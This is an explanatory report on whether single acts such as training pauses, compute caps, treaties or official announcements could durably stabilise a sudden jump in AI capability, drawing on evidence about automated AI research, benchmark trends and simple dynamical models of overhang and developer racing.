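# Can a One-Off Intervention Stabilise a Sudden Jump in AI Capability?

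## What is a sudden capability transition, and what would a one-off intervention be?

A capability transition is a change in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that is large enough to alter how developers, states or markets behave. So far, lawmakers and companies have usually had months or years to adjust to each gain. Some researchers think future gains could come much faster, chiefly because AI systems are taking over part of the work of building their successors. A one-off intervention is a single act, taken on a specific date, that is meant to have a lasting effect without being repeated. Examples include a company halting a training run, two governments signing a treaty, or a ministry announcing a limit. Whether such an act could stabilise a sudden transition or would only delay it depends a good deal on how AI progress works.

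### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Building one takes specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. These supply compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In a training run, the developer passes a very large body of data through a network of adjustable numbers, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the network's outputs. Further work, known as post-training, then teaches the model to use tools or to reason at greater length.

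*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, attributes long-run progress to growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives rates for the main trends. Raw compute in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance roughly threefold a year. Post-training adds perhaps another factor of three, though that figure is an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. Their combined effect is equivalent to training compute growing more than thirtyfold a year.

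Chips also have competing uses. A lab can use them to serve customers (known as inference), do capability research, or do safety research. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that compute used for one of these is unavailable for the others. Many proposals for slowing AI concern how compute is divided among these uses.

### AI that does AI research

Until recently, people did nearly all AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They describe a loop in which systems that are better at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. Software gains can go back into the research almost at once, whereas new chips require years of construction and manufacturing.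 If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

When AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement. The term does not imply a runaway process. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon taper off.

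Whether AI self-improvement runs away or fizzles out depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) hold the number of researchers and chips fixed and ask how much a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement. If the rate rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates without additional researchers or chips, and if it rises by less, progress slows. On their rough calibration, one extra point on a common capability index would have to raise research productivity by 15% for progress to accelerate in this way. The recent figure is about 9% and rising. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also places the change at a stability boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence, so a test of intelligence may not work as an alarm.

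Full automation of AI research might have quite different effects from today's partial automation. Using other researchers' estimates of how research effort pays off, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's worth of advances at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes no other bottleneck, but they list several possible ones: scarce compute for experiments, scarce data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can last three months or more. Ord argues that capability cannot grow without limit by a fixed date, however large each improvement is, unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Much slower growth would still leave a legislature struggling to keep up.

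### Two ways of being sudden

A discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend. That trend can be measured against inputs, such as compute and research effort, or against calendar time, and a jump on one measure may not be a jump on the other. Consider two hypothetical labs whose models have gained ten points on some test with every doubling of research input.

| Year | Automating lab: doublings of input | Automating lab: score | Inventing lab: doublings of input | Inventing lab: score |
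|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 110 | 1 | 110 |
| 2 | 1 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| 3 | 1 | 130 | 1 | 130 |
| 4 | 6 | 190 | 1 | 190 |

In year 4 the automating lab hands its research to AI systems, and its research input doubles six times instead of once. Its score still rises ten points per doubling, so it gains sixty points, or six years of progress in one year. This is a jump when the score is plotted against time, but not when it is plotted against research input. In the same year, the inventing lab discovers a new training method and gains sixty points from a single doubling, which is a jump on both plots.

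Shah and colleagues plan for the lab that automates its research. They assume that general capability will not jump relative to its inputs, but they assume nothing about how fast it will grow in calendar time, because automated research is itself an input and could grow explosively. This distinction depends on counting AI researchers as inputs. An observer who counted only chips and human staff would record a jump both relative to inputs and in calendar time.

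For an intervention, the difference mostly affects how much warning a government gets. A government that tracked research inputs could see the automating lab's surge under way, but would get no such signal from the inventing lab. It could attach a trigger to the surge, meaning a condition fixed in advance that starts the intervention when met.

Institutions, however, still need ordinary calendar time to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello. The law requires some delays. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and did so during the pandemic. MacAskill and Moorhouse liken a tenfold speed-up in technology to a century of normal change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty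 minutes a day.

### Four kinds of one-off intervention

The bluntest kind of intervention is a sudden cut in some quantity, as when someone stops a training run or switches off a cluster of chips. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, would cut training compute to zero by making companies spend all their compute on customers. A pause is a cut that temporarily stops a defined activity, such as training models above a given size.

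An intervention that changes a rate slows an activity without stopping it. Applied to capability gains, this is pacing in the strict sense. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month. The AI Futures Project would slow progress indirectly, for instance by reserving 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, or by allowing AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project also uses "pacing" more loosely, to include a full pause, and the think tank IFP calls the term vague.

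A treaty is another kind of intervention, one that changes a rule or institution. It alters the policy regime, which is the standing rule an authority follows rather than any single action it takes. It also introduces verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

The last kind of intervention, an announcement, works only if it changes what other people expect and do. Chan and colleagues suggest that states consider making clear whether and how they would deter another actor from scaling up automated AI research. A rival that believed such a statement might never start scaling up.

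Unlike all of these, standing regulation acts repeatedly. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), each time a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain work, other developers pause related work, and everyone resumes only after meeting safety thresholds. IFP's version of pacing is also a continuing rule. If automated research crosses a threshold of severe risk, companies get incentives to shift people and compute towards safety work or wider use of existing AI.

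The line between one-off and ongoing interventions is blurry. Two presidents sign a treaty once, for example, but it needs upkeep in the form of repeated inspections. In assessing the signing as a one-off intervention, we should ask how much of the treaty's effect would last if the inspections stopped.

### What it means for an intervention to hold

An intervention works if its effect lasts after it ends and no larger jump follows. Both conditions are hard to meet in AI because the inputs to AI development keep growing while the activity is paused.

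Suppose a government bans capability research for a year and then lets the ban lapse. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months regardless, so the lab comes out of the ban with four times as much as it had. It could now retrace its old path with one eighth of its compute, where it once needed half. But nothing obliges it to be so modest. If it returns to using half, it restarts at twice its former pace, since in the model four times the research compute gives twice the research speed. The stretch from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts would have taken 18 months without the ban. After the ban it takes about 11. The year's halt has therefore bought roughly five months of delay. (Those last figures are arithmetic on Gan's equations, not results that Gan reports, and the inputs are a scenario's guesses.)

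While an activity is restricted, unused inputs pile up and can produce a jump when the restriction ends. This problem is called overhang. A measure that also slowed the supply of chips would leave a smaller overhang.

A pause that never formally ends can weaken too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause together, one of them six months behind the other. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, because its compute has kept growing. Each side then has less time to catch a cheat, so monitoring has to get stricter to keep the agreement as strong as it was, which is close to the opposite of a one-off intervention.

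A pause that fails this test can still be useful. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference to safety, though it counts built-up AI progress among the trade-offs. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger from every later model to about 36% of what it would otherwise be, and that protection lasts after the pause ends. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the percentage deserves little weight, but the mechanism deserves more. A temporary stop can have a lasting benefit if people use it to build up knowledge, and much less of one if they only use the chips to serve customers until the ban expires.

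### Three conditions, and the use of past cases

Three conditions seem likely to determine whether the effect of a single act can last. Credible commitment means others expect the actor to keep a promise because breaking it would be impossible or would harm the actor. Coherent policy means the actor's other measures do not undermine the act, as a subsidy for new training clusters would undermine a pause. Public belief means the companies, investors and citizens who must change their plans believe the change is real.

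Commitment is difficult here because of what economists call time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce today is not the plan the same actor will want to carry out later. A lab that promises to stop at a dangerous threshold will reach it just when continuing looks most valuable. Rivalry makes commitment harder still. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that each company can slow only itself, so a company that pauses alone may lose its lead and years of effort without making anyone safer.

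No government has yet had to stabilise the kind of AI transition that Chan and colleagues describe. They argue that preparations must be made in advance because events would move too fast for ordinary policymaking. Anyone designing an intervention now has to rely on evidence from other cases, including agreements between rivals. Gan cites nuclear arms limits and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. *Who Can Say No?* notes that Washington and Moscow opened their missile sites to one another's inspectors in 1987.

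Hyperinflations, runaway rises in prices that some governments ended almost immediately, offer another kind of evidence. A hyperinflation is a fast process that feeds partly on what people expect, and its sudden end is one of the few cases that can show whether a change of regime can alter those expectations all at once. The analogy with AI is this report's own, and it is loose because a government that prints too much money can stop printing it, while no single authority controls the chips, algorithms and researchers behind frontier AI.

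## How sudden have changes in AI capability been?

Broad measures of AI capability have so far climbed fairly steadily, while scores on particular tests have sometimes jumped within months. This difference matters for intervention because a government would probably watch the broad measures but would have to deal with particular abilities.

### Why one test can jump while the index climbs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The top score was about 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Growth in the top score sped up once, around April 2024, from roughly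 8 points a year to about 15, and has stayed close to that pace since. The score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, so released models show no clear break from the trend in 2026.

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can all solve, rose sharply within six months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on the Foundation's like-for-like measure.

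A benchmark score can jump that much without a jump in underlying ability. The score is the share of tasks solved, so it stays near zero until models are nearly able to solve the tasks, then rises quickly and flattens near 100%. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's odds of solving a typical puzzle double with each index point and that the index gains seven points every half-year. A score of 0.5% today would become 39% in six months and 99% in a year. Six months ago it would have been 0.004%, which is effectively zero. The jump in puzzle scores would have little effect on the index, because the puzzles are only one of its many benchmarks. Designers also tend to release benchmarks that current models fail, so scores on new ones usually start near zero.

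The software around a model also affects its score. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with features OpenAI had designed for managing its working memory.

The jumps can still be harmful, because real abilities can have thresholds too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks how well the company's models predict the next fragment of text, measured by log-perplexity (lower is better). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation data and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, but groundbreaking results began to arrive only with a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

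However, perplexity is an incomplete measure. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on it despite being almost three years apart, because perplexity measures pretraining and most of OpenAI's progress between the two models came after that stage. He also reports Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

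METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first found that horizons doubled about every seven months. It suspected a faster pace from 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum summary of the figures, notes that this was based on only six data points. In January 2026, METR revised its analysis with longer tasks and more models, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

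METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and by May 2026 its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours. The estimates were already imprecise in late 2025, when METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes with an upper limit above 20 hours. METR attributed that upper limit to noise from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80% success rate, the same model's time horizon was only 27 minutes. The time horizons therefore can't show whether 2026 broke the trend, because METR would have reported "at least" 16 hours even if there had been a jump above that level.

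### The historical base rate and the continuity assumption

*Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, looks for sudden jumps in nearly forty historical trends in technology. Last updated in 2020, it measures each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. Ten events clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

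Even with ten large jumps found, the chance of one in any given trend in any given year is small, because many of the cases were suggested to AI Impacts as likely jumps and some of the trends run for centuries. Whether a jump appears also depends heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons brought thousands of years' worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram at once, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

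This record gives some support to Shah and colleagues' assumption of approximate continuity, which is that general capability will not jump relative to its inputs, though it may jump in calendar time. Their safety plan relies on this assumption because it would let developers test safeguards on weaker models before stronger ones arrive. ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with the assumption, which concerns general capability, but it suggests that a particular skill could still surprise developers.

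### How much AI is speeding up its own development

If AI capability jumps suddenly in calendar time, the most likely cause is AI doing AI research. The evidence on this changed quickly during 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model in question automating any key area of research.

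METR's researchers then spent eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. However, CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR judged AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

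Epoch's index shows no such doubling, and the main reason is probably that METR counted unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see one step up, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. Epoch also tracks the best model from any company, so its index could miss a temporary speed-up at Anthropic that came from catching up with competitors. Either way, a government that relied on public scores would have learned of the acceleration late.

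The estimate is uncertain, and METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the models' abilities. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to keep a road map from competitors and conceded that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the work, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

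Anthropic's earlier figures were lower. By Mowshowitz's account, the technical report that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Neither figure established a sustained doubling, and METR's interval does not quite establish one either. But METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

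Even if the 1.9 figure is accurate, it describes faster progress rather than a sudden jump. A company that moves at 1.9 times its old pace for a year ends up about eleven months ahead of its old trend, far short of AI Impacts' 100 years. The more serious question is whether progress will keep accelerating. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that finding. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, however, puts the feedback from better AI to faster research well below the strength at which progress would accelerate by itself.

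Individual researchers' reports of their own productivity are a poor guide to how sudden the changes have been. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overrated their gains. If the 12-fold figure were anywhere near right, a company whose models improve only twice as fast must be failing to turn most of the productivity gain into faster progress, perhaps because researchers have to wait for experiments to run.

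OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These are again shares of tasks solved, so a doubled score doesn't mean doubled ability. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this evidence less alarming than the Anthropic findings, though it quotes the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth.

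The explanations for the two companies' figures also differ. OpenAI's perplexity curve steepened in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. METR gives AI most of the credit at Anthropic. Both explanations could be correct because they concern different measures, and Pachocki's covers only pretraining. He still thinks AI could produce a rapid series of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics.

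### The cryptography findings of late 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made some headway against the kind of mathematical problems that encryption relies on because nobody can solve them in a reasonable time. It improved the best known attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had studied HAWK for over two years, while the model's work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in fees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The model also found a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

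Two separate sets of findings followed, and news coverage tended to blur them. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newer "post-quantum" standards. Unreleased Claude models had found an algorithm that beats known quantum methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is much slower than existing attacks, according to an Anthropic statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). The attack would need around 2^1000 quantum bits, and reviewers told NPR that such a machine would take more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Anthropic nonetheless lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices that two of the new standards rely on.

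The other findings concern cryptography that people use now. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) disclosed that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in current systems, and it urged operators of sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger standards. A US official confirmed that these weaknesses were a different discovery from the one in the lattice papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models "in recent months". They did not name the affected schemes or publish their methods, but they said that the post-quantum standards do not share the flaws.

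The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat, while a joint statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies said they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The White House repeated the calmer assessment on 3 December, CNA (2026) reports. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two statements concern different risks. Traffic may be safe today, he says, but adversaries are already storing it to decrypt later, so secrets that must be kept for years are already exposed. That reading is plausible, though a company deciding whether to pay for an upgrade could easily have noticed only the reassurance.

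How sudden this was depends on the observer. Inside the laboratories, progress against HAWK and weakened AES came before the disclosure of flaws in working systems, which looks more like rapid progress than a sudden jump. The public learned of those flaws only after the companies and the government had agreed what to reveal. The secrecy gave defenders time but leaves outsiders unable to judge the size of the jump.

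The official response was close to a one-off announcement, and it had an advantage few such announcements would have, because the replacement already existed. American and British authorities had set a goal of upgrading by the start of 2031, according to WSOC-TV's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Other organisations may be slower. A report from before the warning, cited by ITPro, found that only 27% of companies were on course to take the necessary precautions in time.

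## When can a single push change a system's course for good?

A single push can change a system's course for good only if the system has another state it can settle into. Otherwise the system goes back to growing as before, and the push has only delayed that growth. Three small models show this. In each, x is a quantity that someone wants to hold down, and dx/dt is its rate of change.

### Steady growth, where a push buys time

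In the simplest model, dx/dt = gx, so x grows faster the larger it is, at a rate set by g. Suppose a government divides x by a factor F. The cut does not change g, so x returns to its old level after ln(F)/g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Because logarithms rise slowly, even big cuts cause disappointingly short delays. If x triples every year, g is about 1.1, and x recovers from a tenfold cut in 2.1 years and from a hundredfold cut in only 4.2.

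The delay lasts in the sense that x reaches every subsequent level 4.2 years later than it would have, but it still reaches all of them.

The chips and knowledge behind frontier AI behave roughly like this. An owner can switch off or even scrap chips, but factories keep making more. Knowledge is harder to reduce because researchers cannot unlearn a method, so a government can slow its growth but can hardly shrink what is already known.

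In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates algorithmic progress and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips "difficult". Most of the developments he considers reversible are political, such as the influence of AI companies or a state's refusal to accept inspections. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest where a single push is most likely to work.

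### How long would a compute cap last?

The formula applies to a cap on the compute that anyone may use in one training run, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP today, and a government sets the cap 100 times lower, at 10^25. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, training that model will take a third as much compute next year and a ninth as much the year after. It will fit under the cap after ln(100)/ln(3) years, or about 4.2. Faster improvement would shorten this time.

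| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis of the estimate | Years until a 100-fold margin is gone | Extra years from a 1,000-fold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6-fold | Many benchmarks combined on one scale | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 16-fold | Most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025, low end | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 60-fold | Most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025, high end | 1.1 | 0.6 |

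The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That uncertainty alone means the cap could last from 2.8 to 7.8 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its newer estimates as higher but broadly consistent with earlier work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the Rosetta Stone figure as about sixfold a year.

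The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It fits a line through the models that used training compute most efficiently, and it counts post-training, which the threefold estimate leaves out. However, these rates describe how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone has already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a case in which distillation kept 97% of a model's abilities with 3% of the original compute. If a cap worked, there would be no dangerous model to imitate, so the 60-fold rate probably overstates how fast the cap would erode.

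Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The cap would then last two years, or between 1.2 and 6.6 years across that interval. The newsletter calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks saturate before they can show a long trend. Some of the statistics also assume that every lab has equally good software at any given time. If that is wrong, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of the published estimates.

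A cap might also last much longer, though the evidence is too weak to plan on it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most measured gains came from a few design changes that help more as training runs get bigger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) breaks down the total gain between 2012 and 2023, which was nearly 7,000-fold, and finds that only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If a cap froze the size of training runs and left only gains of that kind, a 100-fold margin would last about fifty years. However, the experiments behind these figures used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so the results for modern scales are extrapolations. They also omit gains from better data and post-training. And since a single change of architecture accounts for most of the measured progress, another could use up much of the margin at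 once.

Even on the first day, the margin may be smaller than it looks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. If a regulator estimated the dangerous level of compute from the least efficient developer's models, a 100-fold margin would be only 1.6-fold for the most efficient developer.

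A regulator could keep the margin constant by lowering the cap every year, but the cap would then no longer be a one-off act, and it would get harder to enforce. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a training run that needed 100,000 GPUs would need only one after five years, and inspectors could no longer detect it by looking for a large data centre. He concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

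### When does overhang cancel the delay?

How much overhang shortens the delay from a ban depends on how fast unused inputs, such as chips and better methods, grew during the ban. Suppose these inputs normally grow at rate g, and the ban slows them to rate h. A ban of T years then leaves a delay of T(1 − h/g) years once developers have used the stockpile. If h equals g, the delay is zero, and the progress the ban held back arrives in one jump.

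Researchers often multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that this grows about tenfold a year. Suppose a two-year ban stopped all work on algorithms but let companies keep buying chips, so that training compute still grew fivefold a year, the rate the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the most compute-intensive models. When the ban ended, developers would have 25 times the compute they started with. Without the ban, they would have had 100 times the effective compute. Once effective compute was growing tenfold a year again, they would close this fourfold gap in about seven months. The two-year ban would therefore delay them by only about seven months, and the first models after it would come with a 25-fold leap in compute instead of several smaller steps. Gan's scenario, in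 which a one-year halt caused a delay of about five months, works in much the same way.

A real restart would probably be slower. Chips age, large training runs take months, and some lessons can only be learned from the previous large run. Investors may also lose interest in chips that nobody can use for training, which would lower h. But a ban can also make inputs grow faster. Barnett warns that states expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips beforehand. If that made h larger than g, the formula would give a negative result, and the ban would make the danger arrive sooner.

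The restraint plan he describes would deal with only part of this problem. It lowers h by restricting research that raises general AI capabilities, but monitored data centres could continue to receive new chips, so the hardware overhang would keep growing for as long as the restraint lasted.

### Two stable states, where a push can last

The second model is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a), where x runs from 0 to 1 and a is a threshold between them. The variable x could represent the share of leading AI developers who are racing one another. When x is above a, all three factors are positive and x rises toward 1. When x is below a, the last factor is negative and x falls toward 0. The system can therefore settle at either 0 or 1.

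A single push has a lasting effect only if it carries x past the threshold. Suppose everyone is racing (x = 1) and the threshold is 0.4. A push that lowers x to 0.5 fails, because x climbs back to 1 once the pressure ends. A push that lowers x to 0.3 succeeds, because x then keeps falling to 0 without further pressure.

Observers may find it hard to tell whether a pause has worked, because x moves very slowly in either direction near the threshold. A system pushed to 0.41 takes more than twice as long to climb back to 0.9 as one pushed to 0.5, so a pause that narrowly failed could look like a success for a long time.

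Racing is the most plausible candidate in AI for this kind of behaviour. A company that expects its rivals to race has a strong reason to race too, while one that expects them to hold back loses less by doing the same. Game theorists call this a coordination game. If most developers reason this way, either racing or restraint could sustain itself once it was widespread, and a single act that changed enough developers' expectations might move them from one to the other. This is a conjecture about how developers behave. Some might race whatever the others did, in which case general restraint would not be stable.

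### How one announcement can clear the barrier

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models part of contract law as a system with two stable states. A firm that sells expert work produced by AI can promise to pay its client several times the loss if the work is wrong. A large enough promise is good evidence that the firm still has people who can catch the AI's mistakes. English courts will enforce a penalty above the actual loss only if it is proportionate to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that they would accept human back-up as such an interest, but only where promises are large enough to show that the back-up exists. Firms and clients therefore have to guess what courts will enforce, and the courts' decisions depend on those guesses.

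Bauer writes this as m′ = 1 + λF(m). Here m is the multiple of the actual loss that the market expects courts to enforce, and m′ is the multiple it expects in the next period. F(m) is the share of cases in which a promise of that size would be convincing, and λ is the extra multiple that the law allows. With λ set at 3 for England, expectations settle at either 1 (bare compensation) or 4, depending on which side of 1.77 they start. Bauer calls this dividing line a watershed.

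The shock in the model is a withdrawal of insurance. In January 2026 insurers began to exclude generative AI from some cover, which left less money to back the firms' promises. A modelled withdrawal does lasting harm only if it is deep enough and long enough to push expectations below the threshold of m = 1.77. A deep withdrawal that lasts one period has no lasting effect, since m drops from 4 to 2.51 and then recovers. If it lasts three periods, m falls below 1.77 and then to 1, and is still at 1 thirty periods after the insurance returns. A withdrawal that leaves firms with funds of at least 1.77 times the value of each job does no lasting harm, however long it goes on.

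The system is hard to bring back across the watershed without a deliberate act. If expectations only drift at random, the average wait for a return is about 300 periods when they are fairly volatile and hundreds of millions when they are steadier. But one authoritative statement, such as guidance from an appeal court or a model clause from a professional body, could raise the expected multiple by 0.77, enough to cross the watershed in one step without any court changing its ruling in a decided case.

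This theoretical case for a one-off announcement is about as good as one could hope for, but it depends on strong assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human back-up as a legitimate interest. He chose the model's numbers to match legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and other reasonable choices put the watershed anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.2. Proof-checking software has confirmed the logic behind the irreversibility, but it cannot show that judges behave as they do in the model.

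The model also concerns something that consists entirely of expectations, which a trusted authority can change by speaking. An announcement might change whether AI developers expect their rivals to race, but it would not change their chips or methods. Applying the model to a race between developers is an analogy that Bauer does not draw.

### A threshold that moves

Chips and methods matter even if racing has two stable states, because they can move the threshold. The third model keeps the same formula but lets the threshold a change over time, giving dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a(t)). Suppose a coordinated pause brings the share of developers who are racing down to 0.3 while the threshold is 0.4, and the threshold then falls to 0.2. Whether the same pause ends racing depends on how fast the threshold falls. If the fall takes 20 units of time, x drops below 0.2 before the threshold reaches it, and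 racing dies out. If it takes 4 units, the threshold drops below x, and x climbs back to 1.

A slow push has the same problem. If negotiators take so long to reach 0.3 that the threshold has already fallen to 0.2, the push has failed before the agreement begins. If the threshold falls to zero or below, no push can last, because even a tiny amount of racing will draw everyone back in.

Falling training costs could lower the threshold in this way. If a few developers stop cooperating, the rest may not worry while training a dangerous model takes a whole industry's chips, but they may once a small cluster is enough. Barnett describes a related problem with inspections. As algorithms improve, inspectors have to monitor smaller clusters, and states are more likely to refuse monitoring as it becomes more intrusive.

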